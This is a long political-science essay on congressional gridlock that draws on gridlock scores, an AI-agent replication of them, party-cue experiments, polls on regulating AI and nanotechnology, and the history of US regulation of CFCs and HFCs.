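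The score is biased toward the issues most likely to stall, and it omits most technical legislation. Editorial writers return to unresolved disputes, so a bill that passes quickly and quietly may never get the four editorials needed to count as salient. The score also gives every issue the same weight, and it depends on a judgment about how large a law must be to count as action on an issue.

### A replication by a language-model agent

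Joseph Loffredo and Suyeol Yun repeated Binder's procedure for 2013 to 2024 with CongressRA, a language-model agent, meaning a language model that chooses which databases to search. The agent first searched summaries of *Times* articles and sorted what it found into policy issues. It then searched summaries of more than 80,000 bills for those closest in meaning to each issue. It marked an issue as acted on if at least one of those bills had become law.

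For 2019–2020 the agent found ten issues. Congress had acted on six of them, which gives a gridlock score of 40%. One of the six was "Tech Regulation and Privacy", although Congress passed no general privacy law in those years. It did pass narrower measures, such as the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020, which set security standards for connected devices that federal agencies buy. Under the agent's rule, one such law is enough to count the whole issue as resolved. Counting this issue as unresolved would raise the score to 50%.

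The agent's treatment of immigration in 2013–2014 is a clearer example of the problem. The Senate passed a broad reform, the House refused to take it up, and President Obama turned to executive action. The agent matched 100 bills to the issue, found that one had become law, and recorded that Congress was not gridlocked on immigration. That Congress had a gridlock score of 50% across eight issues, and correcting this entry would raise it to 62.5%.

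The agent probably also made the opposite error when it counted climate change as unresolved in 2019–2020. According to the newsletter Slow Boring, Congress approved a reduction in hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and $35 billion for clean-energy research in late 2020. Those provisions were in a year-end spending law, so a search for separate climate bills would tend to miss them.

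Loffredo and Yun also gave the task to three commercial AI systems. The table shows the percentage of issues each system counted as gridlocked.

| Congress | CongressRA | OpenAI Deep Research | Claude | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 50 | 83 | 71 | 62 |
| 2015–2016 | 10 | 50 | 63 | 48 |
| 2017–2018 | 38 | 50 | 57 | 40 |
| 2019–2020 | 40 | 67 | 67 | 55 |
| 2021–2022 | 70 | 40 | 46 | 38 |
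| 2023–2024 | 50 | 80 | 71 | 65 |

CongressRA gives the lowest gridlock score in five of the six Congresses. One likely reason is that it accepted any law, while the prompt for the commercial systems asked about "significant" legislation. CongressRA ranks 2021–2022 as the most gridlocked of the six Congresses, while the three commercial systems rank it as the least. The commercial systems' ranking is more plausible, since that Congress passed a large infrastructure law, the CHIPS and Science Act and a gun law.

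Loffredo and Yun present the scores as a demonstration of the tool, not as a reanalysis of Binder's findings. They had to review the lists of matched bills by hand because the agent did not always filter out unrelated ones. Their results are still a reason for caution about gridlock scores in general, because a single small law can determine whether an issue counts as gridlocked.

### How often party priorities become law

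James Curry and Frances Lee identified majority parties' priorities from 1985 to 2024 using the opening speeches of every House speaker and Senate majority leader, along with the bills that leaders gave the low numbers reserved for priorities, such as H.R. 1. Of the 312 priorities they found, 152 became law, so majority parties failed on 51%.

When the majority party succeeded, it usually had support from the minority. In 54% of the successes, the majority began with a partisan proposal and dropped the contentious parts to win minority votes. In 33% it sought broad support from the start, and in 8% it traded priorities with the other party. A few laws took more than one path. The majority passed a law without significant minority support in only 14% of the successes, which is about 7% of all 312 priorities. An earlier version of the data, described in Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules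 Maybe Not*, had ten clear wins of this kind among 254 priorities, or 4%.

These proportions have no trend, so polarization has not changed how majority parties win. Over the past 50 years, the average law passed the Senate with 77 votes. Pivotal politics predicts such large majorities, but they are weak evidence that lawmaking is easy, because the average counts only laws, and bills that fall short of 60 votes seldom become law.

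Curry and Lee list seven cases since 2009 in which one party pushed through a major change alone. Six relied on special procedures that avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement. The main one is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Its rules exclude provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue, so it is of little use for a safety rule on a new technology, which will nearly always need votes from both parties.

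### Bills that voters in both parties support

If partisan conflict is what stops bills, bills that do not divide the parties should pass easily. The Cooperative Election Study, a large annual survey, can be used to test this. Between 2006 and 2022 it asked Americans about 103 important bills and decisions before Congress, without naming the party behind each one. About 71% of these had majority support and 49% passed. Congress did what most people wanted on 55%, by passing a popular measure or rejecting an unpopular one.

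The Senate accounts for most of the mismatch. Among the 95 measures that needed both chambers, the House agreed with majority opinion on 77% and the Senate on 57%. The House passed 22 measures that never got a vote in the Senate. This was more likely when Democratic and Republican voters were further apart, but that gap, party control and popularity together explain only about a fifth of the variation in which bills the House passed and the Senate did not.

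The most relevant measures are the 27 that most people supported and that did not split the parties' voters. Congress passed only 56% of them. It passed close to two-thirds when one party controlled both chambers and about four in ten when control was split. Popular measures that did split the parties' voters also passed more than half the time, mainly through reconciliation or during the brief period in 2009–2010 when Democrats held 60 Senate seats.

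Agreement among voters is a poor guide to agreement among legislators. In 2019 the House passed a bill to require background checks for gun purchases. More than 80% of Republican voters and more than 90% of Democratic voters supported the requirement, but the bill died in the Senate. People see gun control as a partisan fight even when a proposal divides few voters. The same could happen to a rule on a new technology. Polls showing support from both parties' voters would improve its chances somewhat but would not guarantee that it passes.

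Like Binder's score, the survey covers a biased set of bills. It concentrates on prominent issues such as health care, taxes, wages and abortion, and leaves out the uncontroversial bills that pollsters have no reason to ask about.

### Success rates by policy area

Another approach is to track every bill and compare success rates by subject. Volden, Wiseman and Wittmer (2016), in *Women's Issues and Their Fates in the US Congress*, did this with more than 40 years of House bills. About 4% of all bills became law, compared with 2% of bills on women's issues and 1% of women's issues bills sponsored by women. They defined women's issues as subjects on which women in Congress sponsored bills more often than men did. Six of the 19 issue areas met this definition, according to the Batten School's *Is There a Bias Against Women's Issues in Congress?*

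So subjects do differ, and a law's chances depend partly on who proposes it. But so few bills become law that almost any subject looks gridlocked on its own. In *Breaking Gridlock*, Volden and Wiseman (2011) made this point about health policy, which has a reputation for deadlock. They noted that scholars of Congress find inaction common in all policy areas, so they compared the fate of health bills introduced from 1973 to 2002 with that of other bills. Popular arguments about guns and immigration seldom include such a comparison.

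Success rates also count "message bills", which members introduce to impress voters and do not expect to pass, such as the repeated attempts to repeal the Affordable Care Act. Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron (2021) studied these bills, and their data suggest that most introduced bills are not viable. Suppose members introduce 100 bills on each of two subjects and Congress passes four on each. If 80 of the bills on the first subject are message bills and only 20 on the second, Congress has passed 20% of the serious bills on the first and 5% on the second, although the raw rate is 4% on both. A heated subject probably attracts more message bills, which would make it look harder to legislate on than it is.

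Cross-party cosponsorship can be measured whether or not a bill passes. In *Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024*, Dobson and Lollis (2026) sorted 147,669 bills into 34 policy areas. They scored each bill by the share of its cosponsors on the day of introduction who came from the other party, so three out of ten gives a score of 0.3. They averaged the scores of each member's bills, and separately measured how often each member cosponsored bills from the other party.

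Cross-party support was consistently higher on international affairs than on education. Across all subjects, the share of support that members attracted from the other party stayed fairly stable over four decades, even as the parties moved apart. Together with Jochim's earlier finding that partisanship varies by issue, these results suggest that polarization does not affect every bill equally.

Science, technology and communications accounts for 3,168 of the bills, or 2.1%, compared with 3,683 for immigration and 16,767 for health. Dobson and Lollis chart only nine areas, which don't include technology, although their public dataset has scores for it. The category would also be an awkward guide to technology regulation. Their example of a technology bill orders a study of gaps in weather radar, which has little bearing on the prospects of a bill that restricts a powerful industry. Each bill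 also belongs to only one area, so a rule on AI in hospitals might count as health.

### Secret Congress

In 2021 Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias offered an explanation in Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring, of why the familiar issues look so much worse than the rest. They wrote that Congress acts across party lines because the public is not paying attention, and they called the part of Congress that works this way "Secret Congress".

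Their examples begin in the last two years of the Obama administration. After years of deadlock, Congress rewrote federal school policy, authorized $305 billion for infrastructure, overhauled the Department of Veterans Affairs and banned plastic microbeads from health and beauty products. Under Donald Trump it tightened the law on shell companies, which criminals use to launder money. In an excerpt on the Dreier Roundtable website, Russell Berman of *The Atlantic* also cites a ban on surprise medical bills and a rise in the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21.

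Elections explain why publicity can make a bipartisan bill harder to pass. Voters increasingly judge members of Congress by what they think of the president. If a famous bill passes with votes from both parties, the president gets the credit, and a member of the other party who voted for it may face a challenger in the next primary. An obscure bill carries neither risk. This explanation extends Lee's finding that when presidents champion an issue, they push the parties apart on it. Bazelon and Yglesias conclude that advocates without the votes to win alone should brief congressional staff and work with interested members of both parties, while the president stays away. They think a public campaign is more likely to do harm.

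Most of their examples are laws that spend money or reorganize programs. The microbead ban comes closest to regulatory success as defined here because it is a binding limit on a product. But it was an easy case, since large manufacturers were already phasing out microbeads and preferred one federal rule to differing state bans. The law therefore fits the theory of quiet politics equally well.

Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* argues that Bazelon and Yglesias may have cause and effect backwards. Popular, uncontroversial bills pass easily and make dull news, so they would have passed even with close press coverage. The article points to the 2021 infrastructure law, which won a bipartisan Senate majority despite heavy coverage. It also cites the wide support for a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, but this is a weaker example because the bill got plenty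 of attention and did not become law.

Two political scientists interviewed by the Niskanen Center found evidence for opposite sides. Mary Layton Atkinson took Mayhew's list of important laws and found that those passed by slim majorities got five times as much coverage as those with broad support. This favors the critics, since it suggests that conflict attracts the press. John Lovett's findings favor the thesis. He found that heavy coverage makes it harder for party leaders to pass bills, because reporters seek out members with other ideas and those members gain influence. His example is the Republican attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, when the party's factions agreed on repeal but not on a replacement. That split was within one party, whereas Bazelon and Yglesias have conflict between parties in mind.

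People who judge Congress from newspapers will probably overestimate how often it fails. *On the Congress Beat* (Curry, Lee and Oldham, 2024) examines news about Covid relief, which Congress passed quickly and almost entirely with votes from both parties. Oldham reported the results in a podcast interview, *How Does Media Affect Our Perceptions of Congress?* (Kosar and Oldham, 2024). More than half of the newspaper articles focused on conflict and stalemate, and about a third focused on progress. Reporters assigned to Congress kept writing through the stalled negotiations of mid-2020, so the deadlock produced more articles than the laws did. On the evening television news, which does not cover Congress daily, about 45% of stories focused on progress and 35% on conflict.

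The critics' objection is sound, but both effects may operate at once. A stronger objection is that the examples supporting the thesis come only from bills that passed. About 96% of bills fail, and hardly any of those made the news. Low attention may remove one obstacle, but most obscure bills still fail, often because nobody with power cares enough to advance them.

### Whether one stall predicts another

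None of these studies reports how often Congress regulated a technology in years when it stalled on guns or immigration and in years when it did not. The closest evidence is Binder's long-term trend in gridlock. If a Congress faced 40 salient issues and each independently had a 60% chance of stalling, the share that stalled would be within about 8 points of 60% in two Congresses out of three. A steady rise over half a century does not look like chance, so something that affected many issues, such as the growing distance between the parties, was probably making them harder to settle.

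This partly supports the pessimists. A technology issue that becomes as prominent as the others on Binder's list would probably face similar odds of gridlock. But another failure on guns doesn't help predict the outcome for technology beyond what that average rate already predicts, unless the odds for the two issues rise and fall together around it. CongressRA's scores cannot show whether they do, because with only eight to ten issues per Congress, chance would typically move the score by about 16 points, and the actual spread is only a little wider, at about 20.

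Evidence from individual Congresses is mixed. The Congress of 2019–2020 stalled on gun control and police reform but passed more than $3 trillion in Covid relief and a record volume of law, which suggests that Congress can act on some issues while others stay deadlocked. The next Congress passed the first significant federal gun law in decades and, within a few weeks, the CHIPS and Science Act. This fits the idea that issues move together, although the CHIPS and Science Act does not count as a regulatory success. Two Congresses are far too few to estimate a correlation.

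Dobson and Lollis's dataset would allow a better test of whether members cosponsor fewer of the other party's technology bills in the same Congresses in which they cosponsor fewer of its immigration bills. A strong link would support using gridlock on familiar issues to predict failure to regulate technology, at least for the first step of lawmaking. However, a bill's opponents lose nothing when it gains cosponsors, and most bills with support from both parties still die.

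Even that test would miss technologies that never reach the agenda. If no editorial mentions a technology and no party leader makes it a priority, Binder's score and Curry and Lee's list both leave it out.

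## What experiments and surveys show about issues becoming partisan

Low partisan salience helps a technical bill only until the parties take sides, and Jochim found that the partisanship of an issue can change. Voters can come to divide over a new technology because they copy their party leaders' positions or because they judge it by values that already separate Democrats from Republicans. If they mostly copy leaders, the issue stays out of party conflict as long as the leaders keep quiet, but if they mostly apply their own values, it may divide them as soon as they hear about it.

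### Following party leaders

Experimenters use party cues to study how leaders influence opinion. A party cue is a statement that a party or its leader supports or opposes a policy. Experimenters ask some people about the policy alone and others about the policy with the cue. The effect of the cue is the difference in average opinion between the two groups.

*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus, reports one of the best-known experiments on how parties' positions affect people's opinions. The experiment covered drilling for oil and gas and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to immigrants who had arrived illegally as children. The researchers varied the strength of the arguments on each side and what people learned about the parties. One group learned nothing about them, a second learned where the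 parties stood and that they were fairly close together, and a third learned that they were far apart. When one side had the stronger argument, people in the first two groups moved toward it. People in the third group sided with their own party even when its argument was weaker, and they were more confident in their opinions. Commentary from the Niskanen Center describes the paper as one of the best demonstrations that the public takes its policy views from political leaders.

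Leaders can also move their supporters in unexpected directions. Barber and Pope (2019), as described in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, found that partisans followed a president toward both liberal and conservative policies.

Party cues have the most influence when people do not know what a policy would do. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019) found that cues had less effect on a policy with an obvious ideological meaning than on a more ambiguous one, the choice between a sales tax and an income tax. Democrats would take either side of the tax question, depending on what they heard about their party's position, until the researchers told them that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. This information let Democrats work out which side their values favored, which limited what leaders could persuade their supporters to accept, but it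 did not bring the two parties' voters together.

*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) reports two large experiments that separated the effects of knowledge and effort. Information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. So a voter who thinks carefully about a rule on chip design but knows nothing about chips will probably still rely on party cues. The kind of information that helped in the tax experiment is harder to supply for a new technology, because even experts may not know who would gain and who would lose.

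The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, Tappin (2023) studied 34 American policy issues and found that much of the variation comes from the choice of issue. Experiments on drilling and immigration therefore cannot give a reliable estimate for a technology that hardly anyone has discussed. Most experiments also measure opinion right after the cue, so they don't show how long the change lasts (*Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*).

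Party cues may also be weaker outside the laboratory. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte 2025) tested cues as they appear in actual news coverage and found that they barely changed people's policy views. Real articles tend to contain more information about the policy than an experimenter's one-sentence cue, and they often make the party's position less clear. But *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard 2021) followed Danish voters whose party suddenly reversed its position on two prominent welfare issues. The voters' opinions changed quickly and substantially, even when the new position contradicted what they had believed before. A single news article probably has little effect, but a party can shift its voters' opinions substantially when it changes position clearly and publicly. A technical issue could stay nonpartisan despite scattered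 remarks by a few members of Congress, then become partisan once a president or party leader campaigns on it.

### Nanotechnology, an unfamiliar subject without party cues

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested whether people would divide over a technology without any cue from the parties. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, and over 80% of their respondents had heard little or nothing about it. In earlier surveys, the few people who knew about it had been the most favorable, and some researchers had concluded that the public would come to favor it as it learned more. In this survey too, 81% of people familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Kahan and colleagues suspected instead that people who already liked new technology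 were the ones who had read about it.

The researchers surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short neutral description of nanotechnology, and the other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its benefits and one on its risks. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, with higher numbers meaning that the benefits outweigh the risks. The researchers also measured cultural outlook with 30 questions. By their definitions, individualists dislike restrictions on markets, communitarians distrust the pursuit of self-interest, hierarchs are comfortable with established authority, and egalitarians resent the inequality they think commerce produces.

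Among people who had not read about the risks and benefits, communitarians and individualists differed little, averaging 2.70 and 2.62. Among those who had read both paragraphs, communitarians averaged 2.54 and individualists 2.73. The same balanced text had apparently made one group more worried and the other less so. These shifts largely cancelled out, so the information did not change the average opinion of people new to the subject.

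The division was small, though Kahan and colleagues regard the result as strong confirmation that people polarize along cultural lines. The gap of 0.19 between individualists and communitarians is about 6% of the scale's range. The difference between hierarchs and egalitarians was even smaller and was statistically significant only by a loose standard.

The party results matter most for Congress. After reading the paragraphs, Republicans were slightly more favorable and Democrats slightly less so, but the change in the gap between them was not statistically significant. Liberals and conservatives did move significantly apart. Balanced information seems to have created a mild disagreement that party leaders could later exploit, but not a dispute between the parties.

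*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarizes two further experiments on what makes the division better or worse. In one, people read arguments from fictional experts whose values they could guess. They tended to agree with the expert who seemed to share their values, whatever that expert said about nanotechnology. When experts who seemed to share their values appeared on both sides, people with different values moved closer together. In the other, the researchers varied which use of the technology they emphasized. Emphasizing consumer products made individualists see more benefits and egalitarians more risks, and emphasizing pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Emphasizing the sale of products that clean up the environment, which was supposed to appeal to everyone, did not unite them.

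These results suggest that a committee's choice of witnesses can influence how a technical issue divides people. If all the worried experts at a hearing looked like Democrats and all the optimistic ones looked like Republicans, voters would learn which view goes with their party.

### Science topics that do and don't divide educated people

Kahan and Rejeski feared that nanotechnology would become politically divisive, as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms had, but a few years later this had not happened among the American public. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) analyzed answers about six science topics from the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large national survey. They tested whether people's views correlated with their political ideology and religious outlook, and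 whether the correlation was stronger among people with more education.

| Topic | Views differed by political ideology | Views differed by religious outlook | Division grew with education or science knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | No | Yes | No |
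| Genetically modified food | No | No | No |

On the first four topics, better-educated liberals and conservatives were more divided than less-educated ones, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the division. Better-educated people may be better at defending what they already believe, or more confident than their knowledge warrants. Drummond and Fischhoff also suggest, more tentatively, that educated people are more likely to know when their political or religious community has taken a side. That would explain why education did not go with more division over genetically modified food, on which the communities had not taken sides, or nanotechnology, on which some religious groups had taken positions that few people knew about.

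Genetically modified food shows that a technology can stay controversial without becoming partisan. Pew Research Center found that 39% of Americans thought such food was worse for health than other food and 48% thought it was no different. Views varied with how much people cared about food issues, not with party affiliation.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The climate results come from only 141 people. The question on genetically modified food measured willingness to eat it, not support for government restrictions. The data also cannot show that education causes the division. A later experiment, *Contested science*, supports the ranking of topics but finds a smaller difference between them. After reading evidence, 11.9% of participants became more extreme in their existing views on climate change, compared with 8.8% on nanotechnology.

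Members of Congress are better educated than most voters and know where their parties stand. If Drummond and Fischhoff's explanation is right, members will divide more sharply than voters once the parties have taken sides on an issue, but their education will not divide them before that.

### Artificial intelligence

AI is a harder case than nanotechnology because it has become prominent, giving the parties more opportunity to take sides. The table compares Democrats and Republicans in recent surveys. The gaps are only roughly comparable because the questions and the people surveyed differ.

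| Survey | People surveyed | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Local elected officials | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% | 32 |
| 2023 | Local elected officials | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% | 16 |
| September 2026 | Likely voters | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| September 2026 | Likely voters | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |
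| October 2026 | The public | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |

The first two rows come from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which reports surveys of 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for regulation rose in both parties but much more among Republicans, which halved the gap between them. If each survey included about 200 officials from each party, chance could change the gap by up to about 12 points, so the narrowing is probably real but could be much smaller than the 16 points measured.

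The officials mostly agreed across party lines on what AI would do. They disagreed more about policies such as corporate taxes, the social safety net and audits of hiring software. Much of that disagreement is the old argument about the size of government. A technical issue can therefore become partisan even when both parties accept the same facts, if the proposed remedy resembles a policy they already fight about.

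The newest polls still find that majorities in both parties support AI regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% want more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% want less. Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (2026) describes a poll in which voters in both parties supported a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers.

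The two September rows come from one poll of 1,007 likely voters, *Trump and AI* (2026). Democrats and Republicans were 7 points apart on whether to put safety first and 36 points apart on Donald Trump's handling of AI policy. Part of the larger gap reflects feelings about Trump, since 95% of the Democrats disapproved of his overall performance. The Republican answers are more informative, because 77% approved of his overall performance but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure. Many Republican voters evidently had not adopted his AI policy as their own.

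Voters also had not settled which party they trusted on AI. Republicans had a small advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

Competition with China could still divide voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially likely to put the American lead first. Support for regulation looks broader when questions don't mention its possible drawbacks.

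*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that political ideology did not affect support for regulating AI, while knowledge of AI and a sense of its risks increased it. Only 2,012 of them were American, so the combined result could hide a party gap in the United States.

Legislators do divide over AI, at least when the issue is jobs. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to classify statements about AI and work in 1,514,950 speeches that members of 33 national parliaments gave between 2023 and 2026. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly wanted to promote AI, and the radical left mostly wanted to restrict it. Social democrats leaned toward promotion, and greens split evenly. Parties in government were also more likely than parties in opposition to describe AI as an opportunity, even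 after the researchers controlled for ideology. This fits Lee's theory that competition for power itself creates disagreement.

Speeches about AI and work still made up less than 1% of parliamentary speeches in 2026, so legislators began to divide well before the subject became a major part of debate. But jobs are the part of AI policy closest to the traditional dispute between left and right, and the same parties may divide less over other parts, such as tests for dangerous capabilities.

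### From opinions to votes

A survey question leaves out most of what a legislator has to decide. Someone who wants more regulation of AI might support a strict federal law, or might oppose it because it would override a stricter state law. The question also doesn't measure how much people care, and members of Congress can ignore an opinion that doesn't change anyone's vote. Navigator Research found growing demand for the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but AI still ranked below inflation and the economy.

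The Niskanen Center's commentary says that regression analyses find no relationship between the public's policy preferences and political outcomes. That is probably too strong as a general claim, although the 2019 background-check bill did fail despite broad support in both parties.

Legislators also differ from the people who answer surveys. According to *Understanding factual belief polarization*, government officials know more facts than ordinary citizens, but on some issues their perceptions follow their party more closely. Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials, the closest available substitute for members of Congress, but most of them did not expect to make decisions about AI soon, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so. They also face much less pressure from national party leaders.

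Surveys are more useful for judging how much a vote would hurt a member politically. As long as most Republican voters want more regulation of AI, a Republican who votes for a rule is unlikely to lose a primary over it unless the president or another party leader makes opposing the rule a test of loyalty. The cue experiments suggest that leaders could do this most easily on subjects voters know little about.

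Members of Congress may already be further apart on AI than their voters. In Mathur's classification for NOTUS, most Republican members were positive about AI and most Democratic members were critical. A member can like AI and still vote to regulate it, so the comparison with voters is loose. If these views become party positions, the Danish evidence suggests that many voters will adopt their party's position.

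## Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the usual example of a highly technical problem that governments managed to regulate. Manufacturers adopted these synthetic gases as refrigerants because the alternatives were flammable or toxic, and later used even more of them as propellants in aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a chain reaction. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and a 1971 estimate had linked a 1% loss of ozone to 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

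### From a scientific paper to a federal phase-out

Congress acted within three years of the paper, while scientists and industry were still arguing about it. Its 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere" in a way that endangers health or welfare, so members did not have to settle the chemistry or choose a limit. The next year the EPA used a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, to ban CFCs as propellants in nonessential aerosols. Aerosol production fell by nearly 95%, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007), a law professor's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties.

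The effort then stalled. The Reagan administration was skeptical of new limits, and in 1982 American delegates to international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. In 1985 researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, a cut of at least half, and eventually their virtual elimination. That September, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

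The Senate consented to the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 on March 14, 1988, according to the vote database Voteview. The vote required less of senators than it seems to. The EPA would carry out the treaty through regulations under the existing Clean Air Act, so Congress did not need to pass anything else, according to a government memo in the National Security Archive.

The clearest regulatory success is Title VI of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which large majorities in both parties supported. It set dates for ending the production of CFCs and halons, and directed the EPA to move faster if the science or the Montreal Protocol required it and to decide which substitutes were safe. In 1992 the United States moved the deadline for ending CFC production from 2000 to the end of 1995.

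### Why the producers stopped resisting

Consumers had weakened the industry's position before any agency acted. News coverage of the ozone theory led Americans to cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. Sunstein attributes the drop to the fact that people could easily picture the harm, skin cancer, and to the small sacrifice of giving up spray cans. The 1978 ban therefore cost little, and American producers had less to lose from a treaty than their European competitors.

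DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, resisted at first. One of its executives told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". In 1986, after American companies had made progress on safe substitutes, DuPont supported an international freeze, and it later pledged to end production. Its reasons remain unclear. Sunstein thinks the company wanted to protect its reputation, that CFCs were not especially profitable, and that American producers expected to do better than foreign ones in the market for replacements. European officials suspected the Americans had secretly developed substitutes.

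Trade rules made it less risky for producers to switch to substitutes. DuPont warned that under a narrow agreement, other manufacturers would move production to countries that had not signed. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries outside it and allows trade sanctions against members that break its rules. A company that invested in substitutes could therefore expect a large market for them.

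Within the administration, the Office of Management and Budget opposed strong controls and the EPA favored them. A cost-benefit study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls. In 1985 dollars, the EPA estimated that controls would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of $1,373 billion if the country acted alone and $3,575 billion if other countries joined, or about 65 and 170 times the cost. The benefit estimates depend heavily on how much weight the analysts gave to the distant future, because the EPA counted deaths up to 2165.

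DeCanio's *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) also concludes that economic arguments played a significant role in the administration's decision. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action before the administration settled its dispute, so those arguments may explain why Reagan agreed, but not why Congress was so united.

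### Why the early success is weak evidence

Ozone depletion drew wide public attention in the 1970s and 1980s, but it was not a partisan issue. A Republican president signed the Montreal Protocol, and no senator of either party voted against it. The press covered the subject heavily and consumers changed what they bought. This attention helped the rules pass, so a lack of public attention does not explain their success.

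The ozone case is much weaker evidence of what a gridlocked Congress would do. The parties were closer together then, and Binder found that gridlock kept rising for decades afterwards. Congress was also settling disputes that now look permanent. It passed a major immigration law and a gun law in 1986, and the Congress that enacted Title VI also passed the Immigration Act of 1990. These years could therefore support the view that success on familiar issues and success on technology go together. A better test is what happened to the ozone rules after the parties had moved apart.

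### The attempts at repeal in 1995

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995, for the first time in 40 years. Within days Tom DeLay, the new House majority whip, introduced *H.R. 475* (1995), a one-sentence bill to repeal Title VI. In September another Republican, John Doolittle, proposed postponing the CFC ban until 2000. A November bill, listed in ProPublica's *H.R.2645*, would have stopped the EPA from restricting Freon, a CFC, in car air conditioners. None of the three became law.

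A House hearing that September helps explain why. The American Institute of Physics's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995) reports that the subcommittee's chair and some of the witnesses attacked the evidence for the ban. Kevin Fay, who represented an alliance of 250 companies, did not support them. He said the industry had expected in 1980 that research would disprove the theory, but changed its view after taking part in an international scientific assessment in 1986. Another Republican, Sherwood Boehlert, defended acting on the best science available at the time. DeLay was a senior party leader, but the industry and some of his own party did not support him.

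The rules of Congress also made repeal harder. By 1995 the CFC phase-out was the status quo, so the same obstacles that stall new gun regulations protected it.

### Hydrofluorocarbons and the AIM Act

The main replacements for CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which barely affect ozone but can trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down. The EPA had tried to restrict HFCs under Title VI, but in 2017 a federal court ruled that the agency had gone beyond the law. According to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026), 13 states passed HFC laws between 2018 and 2020, which gave national companies a reason to want a single federal rule.

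In October 2019 Senators John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, introduced the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which they had drafted with advice from manufacturers and environmental groups. Kennedy's state has major chemical producers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) told senators that affordable replacements already existed or were close to market.

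The bill still got stuck. John Barrasso, the Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, wanted language to stop states from setting stricter standards, as Beitsch (2020) reported for *The Hill*. He had not taken up the bill after several months, so in March 2020 the sponsors tried to attach it to a popular energy bill. *Marquee Energy Innovation Bill Stumbles on Senate Floor* (Thomas, 2020) reports that their bill had 32 other cosponsors by then. Barrasso and the White House objected, and Senate leaders refused to allow a vote on the amendment. Kennedy retaliated by blocking every other amendment, and the energy bill failed to advance, winning 47 votes to 44 when it needed 60.

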